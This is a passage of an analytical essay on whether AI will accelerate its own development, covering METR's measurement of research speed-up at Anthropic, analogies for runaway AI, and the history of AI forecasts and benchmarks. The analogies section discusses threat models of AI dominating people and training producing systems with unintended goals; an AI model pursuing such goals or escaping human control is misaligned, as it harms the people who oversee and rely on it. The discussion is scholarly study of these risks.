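Luuk thinks experiments are the essential bottleneck, and simulated a researcher who tests one idea after another. In this model, intelligence only affects how often the researcher picks a productive idea, and a test takes equally long whoever chose the idea. A researcher who picks the best idea 90% of the time can be at most nine times as fast as one who picks it 10% of the time. When each test took 100 times as long, even a perfect chooser needed about 95 times as long to finish.

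Luuk's limit holds only if intelligence can't make tests quicker. But a clever researcher might learn the same thing from a smaller model in an afternoon. Luuk also accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields, and much of AI research is digital. Still, some questions about large models can probably be answered only by training large models.

Thorstad is surely also right that physical limits would end any explosion, and few people on the other side deny it. The two sides disagree about where it would end. Ord lists several possible ceilings, including the best achievable neural network, the best silicon chip and the information available in training data. He warns against assuming that an explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence itself.

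Together, these objections show that Good was not justified in writing "unquestionably". But they don't rule out AI research becoming too fast to control, which would require much less than the singularity that Thorstad argues against.

### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

When Thorstad wrote, there was hardly any direct evidence about whether AI was speeding up its own development, but there is some now. El Louadi wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had yet observed sustained self-improvement. METR staff then spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. It guessed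 that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

The published measurement behind this is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Growth on the index was 1.9 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

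The index measures performance on well-specified tasks, most of which have clear answers. It doesn't directly measure skill at AI research, and METR is uncertain how scores on the index relate to broader abilities. "Twice as fast" is accurate only if a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point near the bottom. Other measures, such as how well a model predicts text, may give different rates.

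A new method can evidently also speed up progress without feedback. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that a similar index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's baseline period begins in March 2024, though, so the doubling at Anthropic seems to be in addition to most of that earlier acceleration.

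The 80% figure therefore matters most for Good's argument, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, and that a lasting change is visible only when the unreleased models are included.

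Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause. But researchers also need computing power to test ideas, so a company whose researchers have more ideas has good reason to buy more. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If AI doubles the labour and the company doubles the computing power to match, progress doubles, and nearly half of the gain comes from the computing power. AI would still have prompted the purchase, but this kind of feedback depends on chips and budgets, which governments can restrict.

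Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, asks how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra, who is at METR but had no part in the assessment, reasons as follows:

1. Overall progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training. If better methods alone are to double it, they must arrive perhaps two to three times as fast as before.
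2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or about four to nine times.
3. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speed-up now needs to be roughly tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, but thinks a naive extrapolation from the acceleration implies superintelligence within a year.

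Thorstad's supporters could cite the same numbers as evidence of serious bottlenecks. On Cotra's account, researchers who work ten times as fast produce only twice the progress, and they will have to keep getting faster to sustain that pace. The process may still lead to an explosion if AI keeps increasing the supply of labour quickly enough.

### Measuring skill at AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, though some test relevant skills. On CORE-Bench, models try to reproduce the results of published papers using the papers' code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing other people's results is part of research, but a system could do it perfectly without producing a new idea.

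In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people worked for eight hours on making a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave each person one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The study directly measures how much a better model helps with AI research, and the random assignment makes the comparison fair. But it was a pilot with a single task, and it measured the combined performance of person and model.

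Bot Mutiny reports that, in the assessment at Anthropic, METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

Neither CORE-Bench nor the pilot separately measures how well an AI chooses experiments, which is what "intelligence" means in Luuk's model. An AI could speed people up a good deal just by writing code faster and still be poor at deciding what to try next. The pilot also doesn't show that G is self-amplifying, since Fable 5 could have been more helpful than Opus 4.6 even if people had made all the improvements.

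To find that out, researchers would have to measure how much each generation of AI contributes to the next. Ord warns that even then, results from a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion, because slow growth at one stage can give way to faster growth later. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times. These are measured in days or months, so people could use them without first agreeing on a scale for intelligence.

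## Analogies for and against runaway AI

An analogy can seem to settle whether AI will run out of control before anyone has measured anything. The outlook is bad if AI will be to people as people are to gorillas. Comparing AI to electricity instead suggests that people will complain but adapt. Such analogies imply an outcome without always giving a reason to expect it.

### How an analogy argues

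In the standard argument by analogy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), two things are known to be alike in some ways, one has a further feature, and the other is therefore likely to have it too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid used such an argument for life on other planets. Like the earth, they orbit the sun, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons, so perhaps they have life too.

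The similarities Reid cited are real, but they do little to explain why the earth has life. In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed two conditions that an analogy must meet to be acceptable. In the familiar case, the shared features must be causally connected to the feature being inferred, and the unfamiliar case must not be known to lack anything essential to that connection. Reid would have had a far better argument if he had known of a planet with oceans and mild weather.

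Hesse's rule is slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as giving light and melting metals, and guessed that metal points would attract lightning too. He had no causal account of this, but the twelve shared properties suggested that lightning and electricity were the same thing and so would behave in the same way. However many similarities it lists, a good analogy therefore needs some reason to think that whatever produces the predicted feature in the familiar case is also at work in the unfamiliar one.

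### Explosions, takeoffs and event horizons

Good's phrase "intelligence explosion" brings to mind a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, which releases more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The outcome depends on k, the average number of further splits that each split causes. If k is 0.9, then 1,000 splits cause 900 more, then 810, and the reaction dies out after about 10,000 in all. If k is 1.1, the number of splits per generation grows about 117-fold over fifty generations, which take less than a millionth of a second in a bomb.

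If better AI helps to produce better AI, then AI research resembles a nuclear chain reaction, in which each fission can cause more fissions. In both cases, a fizzle and an explosion can look alike at first, but we can't use the analogy to predict which will happen. The physicists who built the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, could measure how close they were to a self-sustaining reaction as they added material. Nobody can yet reliably make an equivalent measurement for AI research, where each advance may also lead to fewer further advances as good ideas get harder to find.

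Nuclear power stations also run on chain reactions, with k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, held at almost exactly 1. The term "chain reaction" therefore doesn't imply that the process is uncontrolled, as "explosion" does.

The black hole is a worse analogy. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) traces the comparison to a 1983 essay by Vernor Vinge, who likened the arrival of machines more intelligent than people to the centre of a black hole because he thought nobody could see what lay beyond. In February 2025 Elon Musk said humanity was "on the event horizon of the singularity". That June, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

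Vinge was making a point about prediction, but an event horizon is a point of no return. Inside a black hole, gravity makes every possible path lead further in. Nothing we know about AI works like that. Whether people could still stop depends partly on who controls the chips and what governments are willing to do. The metaphor also fits poorly with "takeoff", since aircraft can land again. An astronaut who fell into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special at the horizon, so the metaphor makes Altman's claim hard to refute.

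The mathematician Klainerman draws a more reassuring analogy, to the seventy-year effort to make self-replicating life from ordinary chemicals. Chemists can produce many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another, and reactions that work alone may fail when another compound is present. Klainerman expects a similar gap between AI that improves parts of itself under human direction and AI that keeps improving without help.

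The analogy with chemists trying to build a living cell is a good warning against assuming that partial successes will add up to a complete one. But chemists have no half-living cell to start from, whereas AI research already works with people doing it. Companies can automate it one job at a time and check whether it still works.

### Gorillas, chimpanzees and Einstein

A gorilla is much stronger than a person, but gorillas now survive only where people let them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, and the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo named the general version the second species argument. In this argument, people dominate the other apes because people are more intelligent, so a more intelligent "species" of machine would dominate people.

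Whether the analogy with human dominance works depends on how humans became dominant. One person dropped into the rainforest with no tools or training wouldn't dominate anything. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that the human capacity to learn from other people's experience is arguably the secret of our evolutionary success. AI shares this advantage to a large degree, because a language model starts with much of what people have written down, and its developers can copy whatever it learns in further training.

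But gorillas also suffered because humans had goals of their own, such as using the gorillas' land. It is less certain that AI will have goals of its own. Gorillas had no say in what humans would be like, whereas people design AI, test it and can decline to build it. How reassuring this is depends on how well they design and test it.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak criticised the comparison in 2023, in Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*. Intelligence and agency evolved together in humans, but engineers may be able to build one without the other. Barak accepts that somebody will eventually make an AI that resembles an individual creature with its own goals, but doubts that most strong AIs will be like that. As a forecast about typical systems, this seems reasonable. It is less comforting about runaway AI, since one system of the wrong kind might be enough.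 (That system would have to contend with people who had many powerful AIs of the obedient kind, which is more than the gorillas had.)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, observed that people imagine a scale of intelligence running from the village idiot to Einstein. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, he argued, the idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point. An AI that surpasses chimpanzees might therefore surpass every human very soon afterwards.

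The picture assumes that abilities lie along a single line and that AI moves along it at a steady pace. Greenblatt's chess program was a moderately good player in 1967, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, so machines took thirty years to cross part of the human range. In mathematics, OpenAI's models went from grade-school problems to Navier–Stokes in about three years. The time AI takes to cross the human range evidently depends on the ability and on how hard people are working on it.

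Barak also denies that there is a single line. Even pure mathematicians have no agreed ranking, because each can prove things that others can't. He estimates how long AI might be better than people at some things and worse at others. If the hardest human skill takes 1,000 times as much computing power to match as the easiest, and computing power doubles every two years (about tenfold every seven), this mixed period lasts about 21 years. The reasoning is sound, but the answer depends heavily on the growth rate. At tenfold growth a year, which is closer to the recent pace if one counts better methods and bigger budgets, it would last three years.

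### What natural selection was "trying" to do

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) use an analogy with evolution to argue that an AI trained to behave well will probably end up wanting something else. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies of themselves, but it produced people who like sweet food and sex, and who invented artificial sweeteners and contraception to satisfy those desires without the calories or offspring that made them useful to genes.

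Natural selection has an "aim" only metaphorically, but the argument doesn't depend on the metaphor. Selection acts on results, and many different motives can produce the same results in one environment but lead to different behaviour when the environment changes. The analogy with AI holds to this extent, because training also rewards a system for what it does and can't directly reward it for having the right motive.

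The AI researcher Quintin Pope made the main objection to comparing AI training with evolution in 2023. Natural selection could change only genes, which build a brain that then does its own learning, whereas AI training adjusts the network itself. Developers can also choose what the system learns from and retrain it if it behaves badly. Pope thinks AI training is more like how people acquire values while growing up. That comparison is more optimistic, but it is also imperfect, because children start with human brains and AI systems do not.

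The differences Pope points out are real, and they give developers much more influence than natural selection had. But they don't guarantee that good behaviour in training comes from good motives. The analogy therefore shows one way training could go wrong, but it is poor evidence that training almost certainly will. It also has no bearing on how capable AI will become, so it can't support the claim that AI will run away, only that we might not like the result if it did.

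### Nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works in which scholars draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They mostly justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm, both technologies' peaceful and military uses, and their importance to rival states. They also acknowledge large differences. AI is mostly software, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. Most of the scholars reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI isn't a particular weapon.

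Hatz argues that these differences matter less than critics think, because researchers use the analogy in ways that don't require a close likeness. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, and make bold proposals respectable by recalling that people like Niels Bohr seriously proposed international control of atomic energy in the 1940s.

The history of bold proposals seems useful whatever AI is like, but the other two uses still need a causal connection. For example, Ord concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that an AI developer can't rely on secrecy to buy time for safety research. The lesson transfers only if secrets leak from AI companies for similar reasons, which they probably do.

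Another work proposes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from building superintelligence alone because their rivals would sabotage the attempt. The idea borrows from nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side knowing that the other can strike back. The difficulty of detecting AI projects undermines this condition. A state can't sabotage a project it hasn't found, and computer chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

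Makrehchi (2025) argues in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that AI resembles nuclear technology in its possible consequences but not in its physics. Fission requires rare materials and large plants, while a released model can be distributed cheaply. The nuclear comparison gives almost no reason to expect runaway AI, because nuclear bombs don't design their successors.

### Electricity and other normal technology

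In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) oppose treating AI as a separate species. They call even electricity and the internet "normal", so the term allows for large changes. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they blame "slippery concepts" like intelligence for muddled thinking and use capability and power instead. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control even when AI is very capable.

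Separating capability from power is better than arguing about intelligence, because a system can be highly intelligent and have no access to anything. The comparison with electricity is good evidence about how fast AI will spread through the economy, but weak evidence about how fast AI itself will improve. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors, largely because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around them, and hospitals and law firms will face similar delays with AI. But generators never helped to invent better generators, whereas AI can be used to develop AI, and a company that does this is its own customer and can reorganise in weeks.

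*AI is not normal technology* makes a related objection. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* objects to the word "normal". Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI, which few people would call normal.

"Normal" may well be a suitcase word too. It can mean slow, familiar, controllable or harmless, and a reader who accepts that AI is slow may conclude that it is harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor also use the phrase "AI as normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction and a recommendation. A reviewer for the legal site Jotwell admires it as a potential catchphrase and expects people to misinterpret it in constructive ways.

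Makrehchi makes a broader historical argument for calm. He says history has no true singularities, because societies eventually absorbed every great disruption, from printing to nuclear weapons. His list includes the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between continents after 1492, which he describes as "absorbed within evolving state and market dynamics". But disease, war and enslavement killed most of the indigenous people of the Americas, and the states and markets that absorbed the disruption were mainly those of the newcomers. Past disruptions look manageable from the survivors' point of view, so the analogy is reassuring only if we will be among the survivors. Makrehchi doesn't rely on it entirely, and accepts that AI carries a small risk of something much worse.

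### Libraries, markets, parrots and blurry copies

Farrell and colleagues argue that large models are better understood as technologies that let people use information other people have gathered, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, than as agents. A price, for instance, condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, and loses most of the detail. A language model similarly condenses an enormous body of text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is indirectly using what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

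The likeness between AI models and earlier technologies such as print and markets supports several useful predictions. For example, print and markets changed who profits from information, and models trained on other people's writing should do so too, for much the same reasons. But the likeness doesn't support Farrell and colleagues' further conclusion that making models larger won't turn them into agents. People also learn most of what they know from their culture, and they are agents. Unlike library catalogues, AI systems now carry out parts of AI research. Farrell and colleagues do allow that other kinds of AI might become agents some day.

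If AI is like a market, people could still lose control of it without its ever becoming an agent. A market has no mind, yet it can damage the climate or collapse, as in 2008, without anyone choosing it. Farrell and colleagues themselves say that models have more potential impact when understood as cultural technologies.

Other analogies make AI seem much less capable. In 2021 Bender and others called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together phrases by probability, without reference to meaning. In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web, referring to the image format that saves space by discarding detail.

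Barak tests the comparison of language models to parrots on two versions of GPT-3. The larger version was only slightly better at imitating text, giving the correct next piece of text a typical probability of 17.7%, compared with 14% for the smaller one. But it subtracted three-digit numbers with 94.2% accuracy, compared with 9.2%. Describing the models only as imitators therefore leaves out what matters most, the large gain in ability.

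The JPEG comparison explains why a model may reproduce a quotation imprecisely, but it wrongly suggests that a model can't contain anything better than the original. The most compact way to store a million correct subtractions is to store the rule for subtracting, which also works on numbers that weren't in the original. *Six misconceptions about large language models* calls this kind of dismissal the mirror image of anthropomorphism. The dismissal treats next-word prediction as proof that a model understands nothing, much as anthropomorphism treats fluent answers as proof of a humanlike mind.

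### What a metaphor does to policy

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collects 55 analogies for AI and notes what each tends to bring to policymakers' attention. He sorts them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, or what its side effects are.

| AI as... | Draws attention to |
|---|---|
| A black box | Opacity and missing accountability, though it can hide the human choices behind a system |
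| An evolutionary process | Unpredictable results and perverse solutions |
| A tool | Reliability and engineering |
| A strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | Races between states and the spread of the technology |
| A pollutant of society | Damage to the quality of online information |

The choice of analogy can have legal consequences. Lawyers have compared autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers and animals used in combat, and each comparison implies different rules. In copyright cases, artists have called image generators collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders compare the software to an art inspector who measures pictures and keeps only the measurements.

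Maas thinks a metaphor can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. He recommends asking which features it hides and which other metaphors one could have chosen. This is sensible advice for drafting a law, but it is too lenient about analogies that people use to make predictions, such as "AI is like a parrot, so it will never do new mathematics", which turned out to be wrong.

Mitchell's 2024 essay in Science, *The metaphors of artificial intelligence*, focuses on metaphors that present AI as a mind. Neil Selwyn, a professor of education, summarises the essay in the National Education Policy Center's *AI … Minding Our Language* as saying that such metaphors are built into the field's vocabulary, in terms such as "neural networks" and "machine learning". They make it seem natural to give a chatbot an IQ test or to let one replace a counsellor.

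Mitchell developed the argument in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). She calls the name "artificial intelligence" the field's original sin, and recalls that two other founders, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, preferred "complex information processing". Her best example is Microsoft head Satya Nadella's defence of training AI on copyrighted books, in which he said that people also read textbooks and learn from them. Mitchell replies that nobody could make this case if we thought of the model as a library.

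The reply shows how much Nadella's argument relies on the metaphor, but it overreaches, because companies could still have a case without the metaphor. In 2015 an American appeals court allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search tool, and the ruling did not depend on treating the tool as a person.

Mitchell also thinks people who picture AI as an agent with a humanlike urge for power will want stricter regulation than people who picture it as a tool. That may be true of many people, but the case for strict rules doesn't depend on AI having humanlike urges, just as Bostrom's warning didn't depend on AI being conscious.

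### Whether anyone can do without analogies

Barak believes that deep learning is fundamentally new and that no single metaphor captures it. He distrusts articles that argue from the claim that AI is just like X, whether they conclude that AI is nothing new or that it will certainly cause Y. At most, he would say that "this aspect of AI is like X". He jokes that the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, is the perfect metaphor for AI because nobody knows what a shoggoth is, so everybody can agree.

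Barak himself reasons from humans to machines, although he warns against this kind of inference when the subject is chimpanzees. He thinks that highly intelligent AIs won't pursue one goal fanatically, because people have learned to spread their investments and AIs will be at least as wise. He also assumes that the AI would have something to lose by our standards. And diversifying is compatible with having a single goal, since a person who spreads their investments still wants only to get richer.

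Some writers think analogies for AI are unavoidable. *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition* draws on the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson, who held that people understand unfamiliar things largely in terms of familiar ones. Mitchell's Science essay, excerpted in RightsTech's *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (2024), cites the view that, with AI, "metaphors are all we have for the moment".

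There is much truth in this. The word "computer" once meant a person who did calculations for a living, and even the growth equation relies on an analogy. Economists developed the model behind it to describe human researchers, and nobody knows whether a million copies of one AI would duplicate one another's work more than a million people would.

Besides drawing analogies, people can measure how much faster AI makes research, or change a test to see whether a system is only repeating its training data. An analogy can suggest which measurement to make, but it loses most of its authority once somebody has made that measurement. Franklin seems to have understood this. After listing twelve likenesses between lightning and electricity, he wrote "Let the experiment be made," proposing to test whether points attract lightning too.

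## The historical record of predictions, passed tests and AGI announcements

People have often said what a machine would need to do some task, and a machine has later done it. Comparing the forecasts with the results is a rough kind of experiment, and it shows that both sides in the argument over AI made mistakes. Enthusiasts expected many successes decades too early, while doubters thought that tasks required abilities that the successful machines turned out to lack.

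### Chess

In 1957 Herbert Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as people do. Dreyfus quotes the four predictions that Simon then made for the next ten years:

- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem.
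- A computer would write music that critics found aesthetically valuable.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov thirty years after Simon's deadline. The other predictions are harder to score, because people can disagree about which theorems are important and which music has aesthetic value.

Loose wording made early chess programs sound much better than they were. In 1958 Simon, Allen Newell and the programmer Cliff Shaw announced that they had written a program that plays chess, though they admitted elsewhere that it still had bugs. The next year the philosopher Michael Scriven went from saying that machines "now play chess" to calling them capable of a good game. In October 1960 the 1958 program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. "Plays chess" can mean making legal moves or playing well,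 and readers who assumed the second meaning had reason to expect a champion soon.

Dreyfus exposed this inflation but made the opposite mistake. He noted that human players examine fewer than a hundred positions before a move. They first notice something promising, such as an undefended rook, and only then work through the possibilities. He argued that a computer could only work through possibilities, and that there were far too many. With about 35 legal moves in each position, looking six moves ahead means examining 1.8 billion positions.

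Dreyfus doubted that programmers could overcome this by telling the machine which positions are dangerous. What counts as danger depends on the rest of the board, including which other pieces are in danger, so a precise enough definition would be circular. He concluded that the limits of such programs would become "a matter of principle".

Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so it could get through 1.8 billion in nine seconds. It judged each position fairly crudely and made up for this by looking further ahead. Dreyfus may well have described human players correctly, but that was no guide to what a machine needed. (He did better when he suggested that a player who could call on a computer to check variations would be a formidable opponent. Kasparov began promoting such contests in 1998, and for some years the combined teams were stronger than people or computers alone.)

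The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was even more clearly wrong to doubt what a chess program could do. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. Simon and Hofstadter disagreed about how soon a computer would become champion, but both expected machines to have much broader abilities by then. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion, could only play chess.

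### Go, pronouns and driving

Go has about 250 legal moves per turn, so Deep Blue's method would not have worked for Go. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat people at the game. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

AlphaGo learned first from millions of positions in strong human players' games, then by playing against versions of itself. One neural network picked out promising moves and another estimated who was winning, so the program had to search only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. The networks' role is rather like the noticing that Dreyfus thought essential. He was right that working through possibilities wouldn't be enough for Go, but wrong to think a digital computer could do little else.

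A later program, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi in much the same way. But Go programs did not acquire every ability that a skilled human player has. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a program much stronger than any human, in 14 of 15 games. Pelrine slowly surrounded a large group of its stones while drawing its moves to other parts of the board, a plan that a decent human opponent would have noticed.

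The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense in 2011 and named it after Terry Winograd, who had devised the first example. A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", and the machine has to work out what "it" refers to. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque expected that a machine would have to reason with knowledge about the world to answer such questions, because grammar doesn't help and a web search helps little.

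In a 2016 Winograd schema contest, the best program got 58% right, little better than guessing. By 2019, language models with extra training on similar sentences were getting about 90%. But some schemas contained clues. In "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators", a program can pick the lions just because "lions" and "predators" often appear together. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which two of the test's designers helped to write, concludes that machines had beaten the test without acquiring common sense. That view was reasonable for the models of 2019 but is less plausible for later ones, which can also handle versions designed to remove such clues.

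Predictions about driverless cars proved both too pessimistic and too optimistic within fifteen years. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that is very hard to reduce to rules. That year, the best driverless vehicle in a race across the Mojave desert covered about seven miles of a course of roughly 140 miles. Five vehicles finished a similar race in 2005, and in 2010 Google revealed that its cars had been driving themselves on public roads.

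Then the forecasts became too hopeful. In 2016 Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels in a commercial ride service by 2021, and in April 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million robotaxis the following year. In October 2020 Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless ride service to the public, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Whether driverless cars arrived on time depends on whether "arrive" means someone can ride in one or most people can.

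These self-driving forecasts look like cases of the first-step fallacy, since ordinary driving is easier to automate than the rare situations, which take years. Waymo built a system that drove well but could do nothing else, and it relied on expensive sensors, detailed maps and staff who could give a car remote guidance when its software could not resolve a situation.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to be hard to prepare for. In the original version, ARC-AGI-1, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024, and many people took this as a sign that language models couldn't handle anything really new. That December, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%.

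A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's competition and the best score was 24%. It identifies the year's main theme as the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves its attempt at each puzzle.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out earlier in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September, and its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens by giving the model's score as 99.9%.

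ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's model and let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. Astra scored 99.9% in another set-up, which preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long histories. Reasoning effort explained little of the difference, since Astra still scored 96.7% in the second set-up with its effort set to "none".

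The 99.9% figure seems better for comparing Astra with people, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago as they play the games. The standard set-up is better for comparing different companies' models, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in that set-up. Any description of Astra's capability is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the set-up.

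ARC Prize also admits that it underestimated AI. Before launching the test, it expected that AI would need many more actions than people to learn each game, even when it succeeded. It had about 500 members of the public play, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. In the more generous set-up, Astra used fewer actions than this on 96% of levels. That run cost $17,332, enough to pay human testers to attempt about 1,350 games.

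This is strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat what they have read. But ARC Prize warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike most situations in life.

### The mathematics of 2026

In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved results in school geometry, said that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised one of the program's proofs as one that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that Pappus of Alexandria had known the proof in about 300 AD.

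The results of 2026 are much harder to dismiss. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it, and many expected a proof to need deep new ideas. In November 2026, 63 years after Gelernter's deadline for a theorem in number theory, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that a computer can check the proof line by line.

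OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution in September. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The dispute affects how original the system seems, but not whether the proof is correct.

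Deep Blue's engineers built special chips for chess, whereas the systems behind these proofs belong to families of language models that also write software and answer questions about tax. In these cases, success did come with many other abilities. But Alpöge guided Claude through much of the Riemann proof, so it does not measure what Claude can do alone.

### What the famous cases leave out

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait |
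|---|---|---|
| A machine that reads a whole printed page (Erwin Reifler, 1957) | About 2 years | About 19 years |
| A computer chess champion (Simon, 1957) | Up to 10 years | 40 years |
| A computer that beats people at Go (Hut, 1997) | Perhaps 100 years or more | 19 years |
| A million robotaxis (Musk, 2019) | About 1 year | More than 7 years |

The misses are large in both directions, but four forecasts can't show which kind of error is more common. People also tend to remember forecasts that failed badly and forget those that were only a year out. Dreyfus remarks that Bar-Hillel liked to collect unfulfilled prophecies, and Dreyfus clearly collected them himself.

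A list of failed predictions will also include a mistaken enthusiast sooner than an equally mistaken doubter. A prediction that a machine will succeed within ten years can be proven wrong once the ten years are up, but a prediction that no machine ever will can be proven wrong only when one does.

Most milestones are famous because machines passed them, which biases the list. Suppose people had proposed 50 tests of intelligence by 1980 and machines have since passed 20. Someone who writes a history of only the passed tests will count 20 passes out of 20 and may conclude that machines eventually pass every test.

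A history of AI predictions can miss that a forecast has come partly true. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Language models can now discuss Shakespeare and tell jokes, but garages still employ people to service cars.

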